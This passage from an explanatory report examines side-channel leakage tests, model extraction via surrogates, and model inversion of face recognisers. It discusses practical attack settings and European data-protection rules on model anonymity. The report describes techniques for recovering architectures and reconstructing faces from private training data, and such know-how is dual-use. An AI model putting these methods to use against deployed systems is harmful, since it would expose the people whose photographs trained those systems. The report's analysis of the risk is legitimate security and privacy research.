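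t = (μ_f − μ_r) / √(σ_f²/N_f + σ_r²/N_r)

Here μ is the average measurement, σ² the variance and N the number of traces for the fixed (f) and random (r) sets. The limits are again 4.5 and −4.5. If the sets do not differ, random noise produces a score outside these limits about 6.8 times in a million.

TVLA compares only averages, so it can miss the leak in the masked-bit example, where only the variance differs. Mikulec and colleagues propose a test that compares the whole distribution. For two sets of n measurements each, the tester sorts all 2n by size and counts how many of the smallest i come from the first set. If this count is Mᵢ, the Anderson-Darling statistic simplifies to

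A² = Σ (2Mᵢ − i)² / (i(2n − i)), for i from 1 to 2n − 1

When the two distributions are the same, about half of the smallest i measurements should come from each set, so 2Mᵢ is close to i and the sum stays small. A difference in average, spread or shape makes the sum larger. Mikulec and colleagues set the threshold at 11.18, which gives the same false-alarm rate as TVLA's threshold of 4.5.

They compared the two tests on the shuffled microcontroller, using 25,000 traces in each set. In one comparison, TVLA found no leak, while the new test exceeded its threshold at three moments. That alone is modest evidence, because the test checked 108,300 moments and chance would produce about 0.7 false alarms on average. The attack on the exponent is more convincing, because it succeeded with moments chosen by the new test but not with those chosen by TVLA.

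A device can also pass because the tester collected too few traces. *No TPU Left Behind* reports that most scores in the second layer of a small digit classifier fell below 4.5 with eight very different versions of each layer. That test used 20,000 traces, while the main experiment with the same kind of network used 100,000. A real leak that scores 4.5 with 20,000 traces would score about 10 with 100,000.

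A high score, however, does not prove that an attacker can extract the weights, because the test detects any dependence on the input. The first layer processes the input directly, and in the same digit classifier it still scored 42. Some of that signal reveals nothing new to an attacker who chose the picture, but it could expose private data if a user submitted the picture.

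## How realistic are these attacks outside the laboratory?

In principle, an attacker could combine the two kinds of attack. The attacker would use a side channel to learn the target's architecture, train a surrogate with that architecture on the target's outputs, and then run white-box model inversion on the surrogate to produce faces of people in the private training set. Researchers have tested parts of this chain, but no published experiment appears to have run all of it against one target.

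The architecture alone contains no information about the people in the training set. If two companies trained the same ResNet-50 on photographs of different customers, an attacker who recovered only the architecture would get the same result from both. The surrogate learns about the customers only from the target's outputs, so the attacker needs query access as well as a side channel. But query access alone is enough to attempt inversion, as in LOKT, so adding a side channel is worthwhile only if knowing the architecture makes the surrogate much better.

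### What a known architecture adds

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Extraction of Deep Learning Models via Side-Channel Attacks on Edge/Endpoint Devices*, measured which leaked facts help an attacker train a surrogate. They copied networks that recognise indoor scenes, objects and birds, mostly with 60,000 queries and pictures unrelated to the training data. The most useful fact was the target's input image size. In one test, the target shrank every picture to 32 by 32 pixels. A surrogate with the same input size reached 88% of the target's accuracy, while one with a 224 by 224 input reached 16%, because it had learned to connect the target's answers with details that the shrinking had removed.

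The right input size gave the best surrogate in 44 of 48 comparisons, and in some cases 30,000 queries with the right size worked better than 90,000 with the wrong one. Knowing the exact architecture usually mattered less, and a more complex surrogate could do better than one that matched the target's architecture. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (2023) reports a similar result for a VGG-11 network, where most attacks worked about as well with a slightly different architecture, though one did much better with the exact one.

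Lee and colleagues also estimated the input size through a side channel and used it to train surrogates, which performed up to 5.8 times better than surrogates trained without information about the target. However, an attacker may not need a side channel to find the input size. It may be in the documentation, or the attacker could train surrogates with several common input sizes on the same answers from the target and keep the one that agrees with the target best.

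Knowing the architecture helps an attacker more with adversarial examples. Xiao and colleagues trained surrogates for five kinds of network, used them to make slightly altered pictures, and counted how often the pictures fooled the original network. The table gives the success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Surrogate's architecture | AlexNet target | VGG target | ResNet-34 target | ResNet-101 target | Vision transformer target |
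|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the target | 47% | 49% | 68% | 58% | 59% |
| Reconstructed by ModelSpy | 44% | 49% | 64% | 56% | 59% |
| Several standard designs together | 17% | 31% | 42% | 41% | 24% |
| ResNet-34 for every target | 11% | 36% | 68% | 56% | 13% |

ModelSpy's reconstructed architecture raised the success rate by an average of about 23 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100, compared with using several standard designs together. Much of the benefit seems to come from knowing the network's family. An attacker who guessed ResNet-34 did as well against ResNet-101 as one with ModelSpy's reconstruction, but the same guess mostly failed against AlexNet or the vision transformer. The combination of designs is also a weak baseline, because attacks using a single VGG surrogate fooled each of the two ResNets 49% of the time.

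These gains may not carry over to model inversion, where the target model can classify a picture as a particular person even if it doesn't look like them. *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (2023) tested inversion through a surrogate on FaceScrub. With a VGG network as the evaluation model, the attacker who did not know the target's architecture did better than the one who did. Attack accuracy was highest when the surrogate and the evaluation model shared an architecture, so part of the score may reflect that similarity rather than a better likeness.

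Lee and colleagues carried out the first part of the attack chain, using a side channel to build a surrogate model, and Nguyen and colleagues carried out the second, using a surrogate to reconstruct faces. Wang and Luan present extraction and inversion as successive stages of one experiment, but they ran the inversion on the original target and used no side channel. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) proposes extracting a model first and then recovering its training pictures from the copy. That method uses the model's weights, so a surrogate that gives similar answers with different weights would probably not be enough.

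### Four places to attempt an attack

The published attacks make different assumptions about what the attacker can do. The table compares these with four practical situations.

| Assumption | Public image-classification service | Rented shared server | Camera the attacker owns | Server room next door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker can submit chosen pictures | Yes | Only if the target accepts queries | Partly, through the lens | No |
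| The attacker sees the answers | Scores or a label | Only if the target accepts queries | Sometimes only the camera's reaction | No |
| The attacker can measure the computation | Only the response time | Through shared hardware | Yes, at close range | Only by radio |
| The attacker can practise on the same hardware | Rarely, because the owner need not reveal it | Often, by renting the same type | Yes, by buying another | Only after identifying the graphics card |

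A public service gives an attacker the access needed for score-based or label-only inversion. But these attacks also require that each class is a person and that the attacker knows which class belongs to whom. That rules out services that label everyday objects and face recognition systems that compare embeddings. Some methods also take tens of thousands of queries. NIST lists query limits and the detection of suspicious queries as defences, but warns that a determined attacker with enough resources can get around them. Response times add little, since they give at best a rough estimate of the network's depth or a match with a known design.

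On a rented server, the attacker's program has to run on the same physical machine as the target. Flush+Reload also needs a shared copy of the library, which customers in separate virtual machines often do not have. If the target runs on a graphics processor, attacks on the CPU's cache miss most of the computation. Park and colleagues' attack on enclaves avoids some of these limits but requires control of the operating system, which the cloud provider has but other customers do not. Lee and colleagues say that the assumptions behind side-channel attacks are often unrealistic and that simple obfuscation can break them.

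The assumptions hold best for a camera that the attacker owns. The attacker can open it, buy a second one to practise on, and measure for as long as they like. If the manufacturer left the model file unencrypted, the attacker can copy it without using a side channel. Otherwise, extracting a deep network's weights may take millions of traces, and the attacker cannot control the pixel values exactly by pointing the camera at a printed picture. With the weights, the attacker could run white-box inversion without further queries. This would threaten the training data only if the manufacturer had trained the network on private pictures, and those might not include anyone the camera has filmed.

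An attacker in the room next to a server room can use ModelSpy without querying the network or accessing the machine. But ModelSpy recovers only the architecture, as Popular Science notes, so the attacker would need a separate way to query the network before attempting inversion.

Xiao and colleagues tested consumer graphics cards, one network at a time. The closest they came to testing in a busy room was adding a Wi-Fi access point, which lowered the accuracy of layer labels from 97.1% to 88.4% at one metre and had almost no effect at two. A server room may have dozens of cards running at once, and their signals would overlap. If several cards share one large network, each emits only part of the pattern. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the signals, but have not tested this. Their method also has difficulty with unusual designs that were absent from its training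 examples, such as kernels with an even width.

### Evidence of real use

The evidence for these attacks comes from research demonstrations. NIST describes real cases of poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model through its training data, involving Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal. NIST's section on privacy attacks has no comparable list of incidents for model inversion or model extraction.

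This is weak evidence of how often such attacks happen, because an attacker who queries a public service can look like a heavy user, and a radio receiver leaves no record on the target's machine. A company that discovered an attack might also keep it quiet. Adnan Siraj Rakin, writing in Computer Architecture Today, describes the research as an effort to study attacks before real attackers think of them, so that others can develop defences.

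### How NIST classifies the attacks

NIST's 2025 taxonomy puts both kinds of attack under privacy, but in different categories. Model inversion is under data reconstruction, and NIST says it produces class representatives that resemble the training images but cannot directly reconstruct the training data. Side channels are one of three techniques under model extraction, along with calculating the weights algebraically from the network's outputs and training a copy on those outputs. An attack that recovers a user's image from a power trace, as in *Leaky Nets*, has no obvious place in this scheme.

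NIST reports that extracting a model exactly is impossible and that even producing a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive. Both results apply to attackers who learn only from queries, and the second describes the worst case. A side channel provides information that the model's outputs do not, and Maji and colleagues used one to recover every weight of a small fixed-point network exactly.

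NIST's taxonomy also links the two categories, describing model extraction as "often not an end goal but a step toward other attacks". NIST says that preventing extraction can reduce attacks that depend on knowing the architecture and weights. Differential privacy protects training data by limiting how much a model can reveal about any one record, but it gives no guarantee against model extraction.

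### When is a trained model anonymous?

For European regulators, the legal question about inversion is whether a trained model counts as anonymous. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not apply to anonymous information. If a face recogniser counted as anonymous, its owner could share it without treating the weights as personal data.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always personal data itself, and that regulators must decide case by case. Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of obtaining personal data about anyone in the training set, either by extracting it from the model or through queries. The assessment must cover all the means that the owner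 or someone else is reasonably likely to use, and should consider unintended disclosure of the model.

The EDPB cites the 2015 attack by Fredrikson and colleagues and the generative attack by Zhang and colleagues. It says that personal data obtained from a model may be inaccurate because an attacker inferred it statistically. A reconstruction can therefore matter legally even if it does not copy a training photograph.

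Restricting a model's outputs is not enough to meet this test, because the assessment should also consider direct access to the model. The required level of testing can depend on who has access, so a model that anyone can download may need more testing than one that only employees can use. The EDPB lists model inversion among the attacks an owner could test for, but stresses that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covers.

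The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) go into more detail. They are still a draft, open for public consultation until 30 October 2026 according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). One proposed check compares two results:

A(D) and A(D′)

D is the original dataset, D′ is the same dataset without one person's records, and A is the process that turns a dataset into the result under test, such as a trained model. If someone can infer something about that person from A(D) but not from A(D′), the inference depends on the person's records. If they can infer it from both, it comes from general knowledge about the population. Wen and colleagues define memorization similarly.

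Checking whether a reconstruction depends on one person's data separates two cases that attack accuracy does not distinguish. In a face recogniser with one class per person, a recognisable reconstruction depends on that person's photographs, because removing them all removes the class. In a network that sorts X-rays by disease, removing one patient usually leaves the typical X-ray for that disease almost unchanged, so inversion would reveal something about the disease rather than the patient.

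The draft also says that a technique can succeed even if it works against only one person in a large dataset, but the attacker has to be able to tell when it has worked. In the EDPB's example, estimating all employees' salaries and getting one right does not count as identification if the attacker cannot tell which one is right. Similarly, an inversion attack that produces a few true likenesses among many wrong faces might not count if the attacker cannot tell them apart.

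Owners also have to consider whether several parties together could carry out an attack. If a business partner lacks the skill to identify people but could easily hire someone who can, the technique still counts. The EDPB expects AI agents to further reduce the time and cost of such techniques. However, it is discussing identification in general, and its view that cost is rarely prohibitive does not fit an attack that needs a second device and days of measurements.

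### Do published attacks exaggerate the danger?

Published experiments can exaggerate the danger because they often give the attacker favourable conditions. Public and private faces may come from the same collection, the evaluation model may accept wrong faces, and the attacker may know the architecture in advance. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) tested a well-known copying attack under more realistic assumptions. The attack worked well when the target and the surrogate both started from pre-trained networks, even if their designs differed. It was less effective when the owner had designed the target for its task and trained it from scratch. Rakin raises a related objection to side-channel attacks that also use part of the training set, because an attacker may have no practical way to get that data.

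Published results can also understate the danger, because a weak attack can make a vulnerable system look safe. Han and colleagues roughly doubled their success rate by changing the learning algorithm. PIPE reconstructed most faces from protected embeddings, where three older attacks had almost always failed.

The first concern is stronger for the combined chain, because an attacker would have to satisfy the assumptions of every step at once. The second concern matters most when an owner cites a failed attack as evidence of anonymity.
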